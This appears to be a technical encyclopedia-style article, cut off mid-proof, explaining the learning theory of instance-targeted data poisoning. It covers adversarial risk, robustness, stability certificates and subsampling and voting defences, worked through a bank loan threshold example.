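# Instance-targeted data poisoning: learning and certifying predictions when the adversary knows the test point

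## Learning from data altered to spoil one prediction

Instance-targeted data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which an adversary changes part of the training data so that the trained model gives the wrong answer on one particular input. The adversary knows that input beforehand, but the learning algorithm does not. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who can tamper with the records from which a bank's system learns. The applicant only wants their own application approved and doesn't care how the system treats anyone else.

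The theory of such attacks has two main questions. The first is what share of inputs the adversary can attack successfully, given a limit on how much data may change. The second is whether a learner can attach a guarantee to a single prediction. Work on both uses statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how many examples it takes to predict well.

### Learning without an adversary

A *training sample* S is a list of n examples drawn independently from the same unknown distribution D. Each example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its label. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 past loans, where x is the applicant's percentile rank on a credit score, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not. A *hypothesis* is a function from inputs to labels, and a *hypothesis class* is a set of such functions. One such class is the thresholds, which assign 1 to every x at or above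 some cutoff and 0 to every x below it. The *error* of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new example from D. If the true cutoff is 0.50 and the learner picks 0.53, the error is 3%, because percentile ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and 3% of applicants fall between the two cutoffs.

The usual definition of successful learning goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A learner PAC-learns a class if, for every distribution that some hypothesis in the class labels perfectly and for every ε and δ above zero, a large enough sample lets it output a hypothesis with error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains that both parameters are needed because the sample may miss rare inputs, which ε allows for, and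 the whole sample may be unrepresentative, which δ allows for. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bank's cutoff would be wrong for at most 5% of applicants, with probability at least 99%.

For a finite class H that contains a perfect hypothesis, a sample of

n = (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln (1/δ))

examples is enough, and the learner can output any hypothesis that fits all of them. A hypothesis with error above ε fits n independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn), and summing this over all |H| hypotheses gives no more than δ. Take the rules that join some of ten yes-or-no attributes, or their negations, with "and". There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 of them, and 312 examples suffice for the ε and δ above.

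Counting hypotheses does not work for thresholds, because there are infinitely many. The *VC dimension* d instead measures a class by the size of the largest set of points that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. Thresholds have d = 1, because a single point can receive either label, but no threshold labels the lower of two points 1 and the higher 0. Intervals, with 1 inside and 0 outside, have d = 2. A class is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite, and the sample size a learner needs grows roughly in proportion to d.

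The definition above covers the *realizable* case, in which some hypothesis in the class makes no errors on D. In the bank example, this means that every applicant above the true cutoff repays and nobody below it does. The *agnostic* case drops that assumption. If 4% of borrowers at every rank do the opposite of what the cutoff predicts, even the best threshold has an error of 4%. This smallest error within the class is called OPT, and an agnostic learner aims to come close to it.

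A *proper* learner must output a hypothesis from the class, while an *improper* one may output any function. For instance, a learner of intervals that predicts by the majority vote of three intervals is improper, because the vote can assign 1 to two separate stretches of the line. Allowing improper outputs can make fast learning possible. Pitt and Valiant showed in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* that, under a widely believed assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm learns rules of the form "(A and B) or (C and D)", with any number of conditions inside each bracket, if its output must also have that form. But as Servedio recounts, a fast improper learner can learn these rules by outputting a long "and" of short "or" clauses.

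### Poisoning for the average and poisoning for one point

All of this assumes that the learner receives the sample as it was drawn. A *poisoning* adversary changes up to b of the n examples before the learner sees them. We call b the adversary's *budget* and η = b/n the *poisoning rate*.

The word "targeted" comes from computer security. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes, using a network intrusion detector as their running example. One axis separates attacks that alter the training data from attacks that only probe a finished system. Another separates attacks that let intrusions through from attacks that cause so many missed intrusions and false alarms that the system becomes useless. The third, which they named specificity, is a spectrum. At the indiscriminate end, the adversary succeeds if any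 intrusion gets through, and at the targeted end, the attack concerns one point or a small set of points, such as one particular exploit. They also observed that targeted attacks are more sensitive to small movements of the decision boundary, because their success depends on which side of it the chosen point falls.

Learning theorists had studied indiscriminate adversaries much earlier, as a form of noise. Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, introduced what is now called malicious noise, in which an adversary controls each example independently with probability η and can replace it with anything. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that for nearly every class, no learner can guarantee error ε unless η is below ε/(1 + ε). They note that 90 percent accuracy therefore requires less than about 10 percent corruption.

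A simplified version of Kearns and Li's argument needs only two hypotheses that disagree on a single input x*, which D produces with probability p. Honest copies of x* make up a share (1 − η)p of the sample, and the adversary adds a share η of copies with the wrong label. When η = (1 − η)p, the two labels appear at x* equally often whichever hypothesis is true, so more data doesn't help. The learner has to pick a label for x*, and if it picks the wrong one, its error is p = η/(1 − η), which is only slightly more than η when η is small. Kearns and Li also showed that a hypothesis that nearly minimises disagreements with a large enough sample has error at most ε whenever η is below ε/4. So the unavoidable error and the achievable error are both of order η.

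The malicious adversary cannot choose which examples it corrupts. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) removed that restriction. Its adversary knows the target function, the distribution and the learning algorithm, and reads the whole clean sample before choosing which examples to replace and with what. The number of replacements is random, with mean ηn. This extra power roughly doubles the error the learner cannot avoid. If x* has probability 2η, the adversary can relabel half of its copies, so that both labels again appear equally often. Any fixed choice of label for x* then risks an error of 2η, and minimising disagreements with the sample achieves about that error.

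A learner can do better if its hypothesis may randomize its prediction at x*. Blanc (2026) shows in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that the best error guarantee against nasty noise then falls from 2η to 1.5η, and to η if the learner also knows the distribution of the inputs. This improves only the constant. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* that a brute-force search for the hypothesis with the fewest disagreements with the data reaches error of order η under both nasty and malicious noise for every PAC learnable class, though the search is usually far too slow to run.

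The VC dimension does not appear in any of these error rates. Learning a class with d = 1,000 takes far more data than learning thresholds, but with enough data, the same small multiple of η bounds the error that poisoning adds. An operator who trusts 99% of the records can expect a model that is wrong on perhaps 2% of cases, in addition to the error from having a finite sample.

### The test point comes first

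That reassurance is about the average case, and it depends on the order in which things happen. In the targeted model, as Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, set it out, the order is:

1. The adversary selects a distribution D. (This makes the analysis cover the worst case.)
2. Chance draws a sample S of n examples and, independently, one test example (x, y), all from D.
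3. The adversary looks at both S and (x, y) and changes up to ηn examples of S, which gives a poisoned sample S′.
4. The learner receives S′ and outputs a hypothesis.
5. The learner succeeds if that hypothesis assigns the label y to x.

Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, describe this kind of adversary as essentially the targeted version of nasty noise. The targeted adversary has nearly the same powers over the data as the nasty-noise adversary. The difference is that in step 3 it already has the test example. It does not choose x, which is still drawn at random, so one can ask for what share of draws the attack works.

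Any poisoning breaks the independence of the training examples from one another. The theory of untargeted poisoning allows for this, but it still assumes that the test point is drawn independently of the learned hypothesis. Under that assumption, a hypothesis with 1% error has a 1% chance of being wrong at the test point. In targeted poisoning, the hypothesis is learned from S′, which depends on the test point x. The adversary can look for a poisoned sample that produces a hypothesis wrong at x, even if that hypothesis is right nearly everywhere else. Even if every hypothesis the learner might output has a low error rate, that does not by itself protect against targeted poisoning, because a different hypothesis can be wrong at each test point.

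### Ten flipped labels

In the bank example, suppose n = 1,000, ranks are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the true cutoff is 0.50, and the adversary flips b = 10 labels, so η = 1%. Without an attack, a learner that outputs a threshold consistent with the sample puts it between the highest example with label 0 and the lowest with label 1. That gap is about 0.002 wide on average, so the error is negligible.

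Now the adversary changes the labels of the ten examples just above the cutoff, which reach up to about 0.51, from 1 to 0. The altered sample is indistinguishable from a clean one with a cutoff of 0.51, so the consistent learner moves its threshold there and mislabels the 1% of applicants between 0.50 and 0.51. Flipping the ten examples just below the cutoff would instead move the threshold down to about 0.49, also causing an error of about 1%. Because each sample yields only one threshold, an adversary who cares about overall error has to choose one of these attacks, and the total error is about 1%.

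The targeted adversary decides after seeing the applicant. For an applicant at 0.506, it raises the threshold, and the bank refuses a borrower who would have repaid. For one at 0.493, it lowers the threshold, and the bank makes a bad loan. Every applicant between 0.49 and 0.51 is open to attack, about 2% of the population, although any single model the bank could end up with is wrong on at most about 1%. An auditor who measured the deployed model's error on fresh cases would find 1% and could not tell that another 1% of applicants were also open to attack.

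The 1% figure is specific to these flips, which leave a sample that some threshold still fits. Ten flips can do more damage against a learner that minimises disagreements. Suppose the adversary leaves the nine examples nearest above the cutoff alone and flips the next ten. No threshold fits this sample, but the true cutoff disagrees with ten labels and a cutoff just past the flipped examples disagrees with only nine, so the learner moves its cutoff up by almost 2% of the interval. This is close to the 2η of Bshouty and colleagues. The same method works from below, so a targeted adversary can spoil nearly 4% of points, and the two-to-one ratio is unchanged.

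Distance from the cutoff protects an applicant here. About a hundred examples lie between an applicant ranked 0.60 and the true threshold. The adversary must flip about half of their labels, or about fifty, to move a disagreement-minimising learner's threshold past all of them. An adversary who can flip only ten labels therefore cannot change this applicant's prediction.

Knowing the test point merely doubles the harm for thresholds, because a cutoff on a line can only move up or down. A plane through a high-dimensional space can tilt in many directions, each of which endangers a different small set of points. Gao and colleagues showed that for such classifiers, an adversary who controls a fixed share of the data can put nearly every point at risk.

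## How damage, robustness and certificates are defined

The number of points at risk depends on what the adversary may do to the data. Gao and colleagues distinguish five attacks, each with a budget of b changes. For each attack, the last column of the table gives the highest-ranked applicant whom the adversary can get the bank from the previous section to refuse. The example uses n = 1,000 records, a true cutoff of 0.50, a learner that minimises disagreements and b = 10.

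| Attack | What a budget of b allows | Size of the poisoned sample | Highest rank within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing | Swap up to b examples for arbitrary ones | n | just under 0.52 |
| Label flipping | Change the labels of up to b examples | n | just under 0.52 |
| Adding | Insert up to b arbitrary examples | n to n + b | just under 0.51 |
| Removing | Delete up to b examples | n − b to n | about 0.51, if ties go the adversary's way |
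| Adding or removing | Delete up to b examples and insert up to b | n − b to n + b | just under 0.52 |

These ranks follow from how many records each cutoff disagrees with. If m records lie between the true cutoff and an applicant ranked above it, all m have label 1. On the clean sample, the true cutoff disagrees with no record and a cutoff above the applicant disagrees with at least m, so the true cutoff leads by m. Flipping one of those m labels gives the true cutoff one more disagreement and the higher cutoff one fewer, which shrinks the lead by two. Inserting a record with the applicant's rank and label 0 shrinks it by one, as does deleting one of the m records. A replacement combines the deletion and the insertion, so it shrinks the lead by two. Ten flips or ten replacements therefore overcome a lead of 19, and ten insertions overcome a lead of 9.

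Replacing is almost as powerful as adding or removing, since the only extra restriction is that n stays fixed. Gao and colleagues mostly work with replacement, and Hanneke and colleagues use a slightly simpler form of it. Gao and colleagues let the adversary reorder the sample after changing it, while Hanneke and colleagues don't allow reordering and count the positions at which the clean and poisoned samples differ. The order matters for a learner that splits its data into consecutive blocks, because reordering could change every block without using any of the budget.

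Papers do not always measure the adversary's budget in the same units. Levine and Feizi (2020) propose *Deep Partition Aggregation*, a defence that trains many models on separate parts of the data and lets them vote. They count the examples that appear in only one of the two training sets, clean or poisoned. Replacing an example therefore counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so a prediction guaranteed against nine changes is guaranteed against four replacements. For a separate defence against label flips, they count each flip as one change.

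### Adversarial risk

Write L for the learner, L(S) for the hypothesis it outputs on sample S, and A_b(S) for the set of all samples that the adversary can make from S with budget b, including S itself. The *adversarial risk* on S is

R_b(S) = Pr over (x, y) from D [ L(S′)(x) ≠ y for some S′ in A_b(S) ].

This is the ordinary error of L(S) when b = 0, and the bank's figure of nearly 4% from the previous section when b = 10.

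Gao and colleagues fix S in this formula and then require a guarantee over the draw of S. A class is PAC learnable under an attack with budget b(n) if there is a learner such that, for every ε, δ > 0, some sample size n gives R_b(S) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ for every realizable distribution. Hanneke and colleagues draw S and the test example together and report a single probability, the average of R_b(S) over draws of S.

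If the average risk is at most εδ, then by Markov's inequality at most a share δ of samples have a risk above ε. For example, an average of 0.1% means that at least 90% of samples have a risk of at most 1%. Conversely, if at most a share δ of samples have a risk above ε, the average is below ε + δ.

Ordinary error is a property of a hypothesis, but adversarial risk is a property of a learner. Suppose that a second bank ignores its records and always uses a cutoff of 0.50. On the clean sample, both banks end up with practically the same hypothesis. But ten flips put 4% of applicants at risk at the first bank and none at the second. The hypothesis alone cannot tell us which figure applies, because the adversary acts before training and what matters is how the learner would have responded to other data. (Attacks that alter the input of a finished model are different. There the model stays fixed,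 and one can measure how far an input lies from its decision boundary.)

The second bank has zero adversarial risk only because its cutoff happens to be right. If the true cutoff were 0.60, it would misjudge 10% of applicants even without an attack. In the agnostic case, the benchmark cannot be the hypothesis of lowest adversarial risk, because adversarial risk is defined only for learners. Gao and colleagues consider comparing the learner with the best learner for the given distribution and sample, but they call this criterion arguably unnatural, because that best learner may be tailored to the distribution, as the second bank's rule is. They instead require R_b(S) ≤ OPT + ε, which means the learner must do nearly as well under attack as the best hypothesis does on clean data.

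### The robustness of a point

Adversarial risk measures how many test points the adversary can make the learner get wrong with a fixed budget, while robustness measures the budget needed for a given point. The *robustness* of an example (x, y) is the smallest b for which some S′ in A_b(S) makes L(S′)(x) differ from y. It is zero if the learner already gets x wrong, and infinite if no attack of the given type works.

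This number is easy to compute for some learners. A nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the majority label among the K training examples closest to x. Suppose K = 5 and the vote is four to one for the correct label. Changing one label leaves the vote at three to two, and changing a second reverses the majority, so the robustness is 2. Gao and colleagues show that, in general, the robustness is half the margin of the vote, rounded up.

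The risk at budget b is the share of points whose robustness is at most b. Call the remaining share the robust correctness, Cor_b = 1 − R_b. Then

average robustness = Cor_0 + Cor_1 + Cor_2 + …

The identity holds because a point with robustness r is still correct at the r budgets 0, 1, …, r − 1 and so contributes to exactly r terms. Take three equally likely points with robustness 0, 3 and 6. At budgets 0, 1 and 2, two of the three points survive, and at budgets 3, 4 and 5, only one does. The sum is 3 · (2/3) + 3 · (1/3) = 3, which is also the average of 0, 3 and 6. (If some points have infinite robustness, the average is infinite too. Gao and colleagues assume a budget large enough to spoil every point, such as one that lets the adversary flip all labels.)

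Average robustness can be high while the risk is still worrying. In the bank example, about 1,000t records lie between the cutoff and an applicant at distance t from it, and about 500t flips spoil that applicant's prediction. Distances are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, so average robustness is about 125 flips, but an adversary with ten flips can spoil the predictions for nearly 4% of applicants. Average robustness can be computed from the risks at all budgets but does not determine the risk at any single budget.

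A related definition does not depend on the learner. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, assume an adversary who can only flip labels and knows the hypothesis class but not the training procedure. They define robustness as the smallest number of flips after which some linear classifier fits all the relabelled data and gives the test point the label the adversary wants. In a dataset of handwritten digits with thousands of training examples, they found a 0 that could be classified as a 4 after only two flips.

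This number depends only on the data and the hypothesis class, so it can overstate the safety of a particular learner. For a bank applicant at 0.506, with six records between the true cutoff and the applicant, the number is six, because a threshold that refuses the applicant fits the data only once all six labels are 0. But the learner that minimises disagreements refuses the applicant after four flips, because the higher cutoff then disagrees with two records and the true cutoff with four.

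Even this simpler number is hard to compute. Gupta and colleagues proved that deciding whether it lies below a given value is NP-complete for linear classifiers, so no known fast method always works. Their proof starts from a classic hard problem, finding the smallest set of vertices in a graph that touches every edge. It encodes the graph as a training set, with one example for each vertex and one for each edge, so that the smallest attack corresponds to that set of vertices.

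### Certificates

A *certifying learner* returns a label and a number k for each input x. The number is a valid *stability certificate* if L(S′)(x) = L(S)(x) for every S′ in A_k(S), so no k changes to the data would alter the prediction. Gao and colleagues require this whether or not the label is correct, since a learner usually cannot tell whether it is. The bank that always uses 0.50 could attach an arbitrarily large certificate to every prediction, including its wrong ones. Guaranteeing that the label is correct requires further assumptions.

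The papers' definitions of k differ by one. In Gao and colleagues' formal definition, k is a lower bound on the budget an adversary needs, so only k − 1 changes are sure to be harmless. In the definitions used by Hanneke and colleagues and by Levine and Feizi, k changes are harmless. Gupta and colleagues point out the same discrepancy between definitions of robustness. From here on, k means a number of harmless changes, so a correct prediction with robustness r can carry a certificate of at most r − 1.

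Hanneke and colleagues call the largest valid k the *optimal certificate*. Finding it may require checking infinitely many possible samples, but a smaller k is also valid, and learners that vote over separate parts of the data can compute one cheaply. To score a certifying learner, Gao and colleagues use its *certified correctness* at budget b, which is

CCor_b(S) = Pr over (x, y) from D [ L(S)(x) = y and k(x) ≥ b ].

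Of the three points above, the learner gets the one with robustness 0 wrong, so it never counts. The other two have optimal certificates of 2 and 5, so certified correctness is 2/3 at budget 2 and 1/3 at budget 3. These values equal robust correctness at the same budgets, which is always true when the certificates are optimal. If the learner could only prove certificates of 1 and 4, certified correctness at budget 2 would fall to 1/3, although an adversary with that budget still could not make either prediction wrong.

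In practice, the learner computes k from the sample it receives, which may already be poisoned. Hanneke and colleagues explain why the certificate is still useful. If the adversary made at most k replacements, the clean sample is within k replacements of the poisoned one, so training on the clean data would have produced the same label. This argument works only if the same kind of attack can undo the changes, as is true for replacing examples, flipping labels, and attacks that can both add and remove examples. If the adversary can only insert examples, recovering the clean sample requires deleting them, so a certificate computed from the poisoned data has to cover deletions.

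Certificates also differ in which samples they are valid for. Gao and colleagues call a learner *universally certifying* if its certificates hold for every possible sample. Levine and Feizi's guarantee is of this type and assumes nothing about where the data came from. A weaker requirement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of a clean sample, all certificates computed from it hold. Certificates that rely on the sample being representative of D meet only the weaker requirement.

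The weaker requirement can still yield a guarantee about the learner's performance. If 99% of clean samples have valid certificates and certified correctness of at least 95% at budget 10, then on those samples an adversary who makes ten changes can cause errors on at most 5% of test points. But a single certificate computed from suspect data provides weaker assurance. The adversary chose that data, so it is not a random draw from D and the 99% does not apply to it.

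### Hidden and visible random bits

Many learners use random numbers, for example to pick a subset of the data. Write r for the random bits and L_r for the learner once they are fixed. With *public randomness*, the adversary knows r when it changes the data. With *private randomness* it does not, and the learner draws r afterwards. Gao and colleagues call an adversary who lacks the bits *weak* and treat the other kind as the default. In Chornomaz and colleagues' version, the two adversarial risks are

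private: average over S and (x, y) of the maximum over S′ of Pr over r [ L_r(S′)(x) ≠ y ],

public: average over S, (x, y) and r of the maximum over S′ of 1[ L_r(S′)(x) ≠ y ],

where S′ ranges over the samples within the budget and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if not. In the private case, one S′ has to serve for all values of r, while in the public case the adversary can choose a different S′ for each. For any given learner, the public risk is therefore at least as large as the private one.

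An adversary who knows the learner's random choices can succeed far more often than one who doesn't. Suppose a learner divides its data into ten blocks, picks one at random and trains only on that block, and one bad example in that block is enough to spoil the prediction for x. An adversary with a budget of one always succeeds if it knows which block was picked, but only 10% of the time otherwise.

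A learner whose random bits r are known to the adversary still differs from a deterministic learner, because the adversary selects the distribution D before the learner draws r and so cannot tailor D to r. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that some learners can therefore perform as well when r is revealed as when it is secret.

Gao and colleagues define certificates for fixed random bits r, so a valid certificate holds even against an adversary who knows r. Hanneke and colleagues model a randomized learner as outputting a probability p of predicting 1, with loss |p − y|. Their adversary can compute p for every sample but cannot see the outcome of the draw, which is the private case.

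### Clean error and instability

Adversarial risk mixes two failings, since a learner may be wrong without any attack or may change its answer under one. Hanneke and colleagues separate them. Let ε be the *clean error*, the probability that L(S)(x) ≠ y when nobody has touched S. Let λ be the *instability*, the probability that some S′ within the budget gives L(S′)(x) ≠ L(S)(x). A learner has high prediction stability when λ is small. Writing R for the adversarial risk averaged over samples, they observe that

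max(ε, λ) ≤ R ≤ ε + λ.

They leave the proof to the reader, which is short for a deterministic learner. Suppose the adversary can make the learner err on x with some S′. If the learner already errs on x when trained on the clean sample, x counts towards ε. Otherwise, S′ has changed the learner's prediction, and x counts towards λ. So R is at most ε + λ.

For the lower bound, the adversary may leave the sample unchanged, so every clean error also counts as a success for it, and R ≥ ε. If some S′ changes the prediction on x, the old and new predictions cannot both equal y, so the learner errs on x when trained on at least one of S and S′. Both are within the budget, so R ≥ λ.

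The points at risk are therefore exactly those where the prediction is wrong or unstable. A learner with 3% clean error and 5% instability has an adversarial risk of 5% if all its errors fall on unstable points, and 8% if none do. For the bank, ε is close to zero and nearly all of the 4% is instability. A learner that always predicts 0 has no instability, so its adversarial risk equals its clean error, which may be large.

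The definition of λ does not use the true labels, so instability can be studied without knowing them. Learning theory already had notions of stability, but they are weaker. The version that Hanneke and colleagues use for comparison concerns whether the prediction on a random test point changes when a single example, at a position fixed in advance, is replaced with a fresh random draw. Prediction stability must hold under up to b replacements, whose positions and contents the adversary chooses after seeing the test point.

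Chornomaz and colleagues state the same two bounds for randomized learners, where λ now measures how often the prediction changes when r stays the same. With public randomness, the proof above works for each r separately. With private randomness, the upper bound still holds, but R can be smaller than λ. For example, a learner might toss a hidden fair coin for its prediction and reverse the result whenever the sample contains an odd number of 1 labels. Its prediction is wrong with probability 1/2 whatever the adversary does, so R = 1/2. But flipping a single label always reverses the prediction for a given toss, so λ = 1.

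The correct lower bound in this case is max(ε, λ/2). If two predictions differ, at least one is wrong, so the probability that they differ is at most the sum of their error probabilities. Each of those is at most the highest error probability that the adversary can force at that point. The mistake does not affect the learner that Chornomaz and colleagues build, because their analysis uses only the upper bound.

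## Budgets that grow more slowly than the data

A budget is *sublinear* if the poisoning rate b/n shrinks to zero as n grows. A fixed number of records, such as 100, is a sublinear budget. So is √n records, which is 1% of 10,000 records but only 0.1% of a million. Gao and colleagues proved that every PAC-learnable class stays learnable under replacement attacks with any sublinear budget. They give one construction for an adversary who cannot see the learner's random bits and another for one who can. Both take an ordinary learner and change only which data it trains on. The designer needs to know a limit on b, but not which records are bad.

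### Training on a random subsample

Suppose the bank has n = 1,000,000 records and the adversary can change b = 100 of them. The bank picks k records at random and trains only on those. Each pick has at most a b/n chance of being a changed record, so the chance that the subsample contains any changed record is at most kb/n. Gao and colleagues set k = √(n/b), which makes this chance at most √(b/n). For the bank, k is 100 and the chance is at most 1%.

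If the subsample misses every changed record, the learner trains on exactly the data it would have used without an attack. With private randomness, its average adversarial risk is therefore at most

(average error after training on k clean examples) + √(b/n).

Under a sublinear budget, n/b grows without limit, so k grows too. The first term falls as it would for any learner that receives more data, and the second falls to zero. If the bank places its cutoff in the middle of the gap between the two labels, it misclassifies about 1/(2k) of applicants. When k is 100, that is 0.5%, and the bank's adversarial risk is at most about 1.5%.

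A larger k lowers the clean error but raises the chance of meeting a changed record. For the bank, k = 1,000 would give a clean error of 0.05% and a 10% chance of meeting a changed record, while k = 10 would give a clean error of about 5% and a 0.1% chance. Any k works in the long run if it grows without limit but more slowly than n/b.

This argument uses no other property of the learner. A proper learner stays proper, because it still outputs what it learned from some set of examples. Gao and colleagues note that the proof also holds for any loss function, not only one that counts wrong labels. Reordering the records doesn't help the adversary, since a random subsample does not depend on their order.

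But the random bits have to stay hidden. If the adversary knows which 100 records the bank will use, it can replace all of them, and the risk rises from 1.5% to 100%. The construction also gives no certificate, because once the random bits are fixed, a single change inside the subsample may alter the prediction.

### Letting many parts vote

The bank can remove the need for secrecy by using all its records. It splits them into t = √(nb) parts of equal size, trains one model on each part and predicts by majority vote. With the numbers above, this gives 10,000 parts of 100 records. Each model trains on as much data as the subsampling learner did, so it is about as accurate. The adversary's 100 changes affect at most 100 parts, and so at most 1% of the votes, even if it knows how the bank divided the data.

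In Levine and Feizi's voting defence, the guarantee for a prediction depends on how lopsided its vote is, which they measured by experiment. Gao and colleagues prove in advance that most votes will be lopsided enough. Their three-step proof covers the realizable case.

**Most models are good.** Call a model good if its error is at most ε′, and suppose that a model trained on one clean part is good except with probability δ′. With δ′ = 0.05 and t = 10,000 parts, about 500 models may be bad. Because the parts are independent, the share of bad models is unlikely to be far above δ′. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent quantities is likely to be from its mean, bounds the probability that this share exceeds 2δ′ by e^(−2tδ′²), which is e^(−50) in this example.

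**On most points, at least two thirds of the models are right.** A randomly chosen model is bad with probability at most 2δ′, and a good model errs on a random test example with probability at most ε′, so a random model errs on a random test example with probability at most 2δ′ + ε′. If more than a third of the models are wrong on a share s of the test examples, this probability is at least s/3, so s is at most 3(2δ′ + ε′).

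**The changes reach few parts.** On all other test examples, at most a third of the votes are wrong before the attack. The adversary can spoil a further b/t = √(b/n) of the votes, which is 1% for the bank. At most about 34% of the votes are then wrong, so the majority is still right. The majority stays right whenever b/t is below one sixth.

The adversarial risk is therefore at most 3(2δ′ + ε′), except on rare samples. Under a sublinear budget, the parts grow with n, so δ′ and ε′ can be arbitrarily small. Gao and colleagues add the spoiled votes inside the bracket, which gives 3(2δ′ + ε′ + b/t). They make δ′, ε′ and b/t each at most ε/12, so the total is at most ε.

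For the bank, using the average error directly shortens the second step. Models trained on 100 records are wrong on about 0.5% of applicants on average, so at most about 1.5% of applicants can have more than a third of the votes against the right decision. The true share at risk is much smaller. A majority vote of thresholds is itself a threshold, placed at the median of the 10,000 cutoffs. Spoiling 1% of the votes moves it only to the 49th or 51st percentile of those cutoffs, a shift of about 0.01% of the interval, so about 0.02% of applicants are at risk. If the bank instead trained a single disagreement-minimising model on all its records, 100 flipped labels would put nearly 0.04% at risk. Splitting the data therefore does not reduce robustness in this case.

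A majority vote of thresholds is itself a threshold. Most classes are not closed under majority vote, so for them the voting learner is improper even if the learner it uses is proper. However, the voting learner resists an adversary who knows the random bits, and the margin of each vote provides a stability certificate.

The voting proof does not carry over to the agnostic case. If the best hypothesis has an error of 4%, even good models have an error of about 4%, and the proof's second step cannot give a risk bound below 12%, however large n is. Hanneke and colleagues therefore describe the sublinear result as one for the realizable case. The subsampling argument also works in the agnostic case, because its first term approaches OPT when the learner is agnostic. Chornomaz and colleagues describe the result as covering both cases. They can also convert any learner with a guarantee under private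 randomness into one with the same guarantee under public randomness. Agnostic learning under a sublinear budget therefore does not depend on keeping the randomness secret either, although it may require a learner other than the simple vote.

### When the adversary can reorder the data

Reordering the data can be enough to defeat a vote among models trained on consecutive blocks. If the adversary sorts the million records by credit rank, each block of 100 covers a narrow range of ranks, and all but one or two of the 10,000 blocks contain only one label. Almost none of the models can then learn where the cutoff lies.

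Gao and colleagues prevent this by assigning each example to a part according to its content. A hash function maps the pair (x, y) to a part number that looks random but is always the same for that pair, so the order of the records no longer matters. The learner's random bits select the function. An adversary who knows these bits can choose which parts its changes fall into, but not how many parts they reach. The clean sample does not depend on the hash function, so without an attack each part is still a random sample from D.

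Levine and Feizi had also used hashing, but repeated examples create a further problem for the proof of learnability. Suppose half of all examples are the same pair (x, y). Plain hashing would send all of the roughly 500,000 copies to one part and none to the other 9,999. The models would then learn from samples very unlike D. Gao and colleagues therefore number the copies and hash the triple (x, y, j), where j is the number assigned to each copy, so that copies of the same example go to unrelated parts.

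With this scheme, one replacement can alter two parts, since one part loses an example and another gains one. Gao and colleagues count only one part per replacement in this step. Correcting this changes only the constants for learnability, but a certificate has to allow for both parts.

Hashing also makes the parts unequal in size, so some may be too small to train a good model. Gao and colleagues therefore use t = 4√(nb) parts and let a part vote only if it has at least n/(6t) examples. To show that enough parts qualify, they imagine the examples arriving in rounds of 2t. In any round, the chance that more than half of the parts receive nothing is at most 2^(−t). So in almost every round, at least half of the parts gain an example, and it follows by counting that at least a quarter of the parts reach the required size.

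This part of the proof is very cautious. In the bank example, it allows for 40,000 parts with an average of 25 records each, and accepts any part with at least five. But fewer than one part in a million would have fewer than five. With the original 10,000 parts, hashing would give nearly all parts between 70 and 130 records.

Both constructions also work against an adversary who adds or removes examples, because one proof requires only that the changes probably miss the subsample, and the other requires only that they affect few of the parts.

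### The cost in data

Robustness requires a larger sample, because each model trains on only √(n/b) examples. If an ordinary learner needs m examples to reach a given accuracy, n/b must be at least about m². The required n then depends on how fast the budget b grows.

For the 59,049 "and" rules on ten attributes, an ordinary learner needs 312 examples when ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. In their bound for the subsampling learner, Gao and colleagues reserve half of δ for the chance that the subsample includes a changed example. This raises the subsample to 326 examples and the required ratio n/b to 326², or about 106,000. The table shows the consequences for different budgets.

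| Budget b | Sample size n that suffices |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 106,000 |
| 100 | about 10.6 million |
| √n | about 11 billion |
| n/ln n | about e^(106,000) |

The class is learnable under all four budgets because they are sublinear, but the last one requires far too many examples to collect. Gao and colleagues show that the sample size stays polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ if it was polynomial without an attack and the budget is at most of order n^(1−c) for some fixed c > 0. The running time stays polynomial under the same condition.

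Their bound for the voting learner is higher. It requires each part to support a model with ε/12 in place of both ε and δ. For the same rules, this takes 3,953 examples per part and, with a budget of 100, about 1.6 billion in total. Hashing multiplies the bound by another 576, mainly because the proof allows parts 24 times smaller than √(n/b), and 24² = 576. The proof works at these sample sizes, but learning can succeed with fewer examples, as it did for the bank with a million records.

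### An attack with about √n changes

The two constructions show what a specially built learner can withstand. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves a limit that applies to every deterministic learner. If a learner trained on clean data occasionally gets a particular test point wrong, an adversary can make that error almost certain by changing on the order of √n of the n training examples.

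The proof relies on *concentration of measure*. For lists of n independent random items, any set of lists with a reasonable probability is within about √n changes of nearly every other list. In 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, for example, about 1% of sequences have 5,117 heads or more, and about 99% have at least 4,884, so turning over at most 233 coins brings nearly every sequence into that rare 1%. A training sample is also a list of independent items, and the samples on which the learner errs correspond to the rare set.

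Fix the learner and a test example (x, y). Call a sample *bad* if the learner trained on it errs at x, and let p be the probability that a clean sample is bad. For any sample S, let f(S) be the smallest number of replaced examples that can make S bad. Replacing one example changes f by at most 1, so by McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that f is at least a below its mean on a clean sample is at most e^(−2a²/n). The same bound holds for the probability that f is at least a above its mean.

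Write μ for the mean of f. A bad sample has f = 0, which is μ below the mean, so

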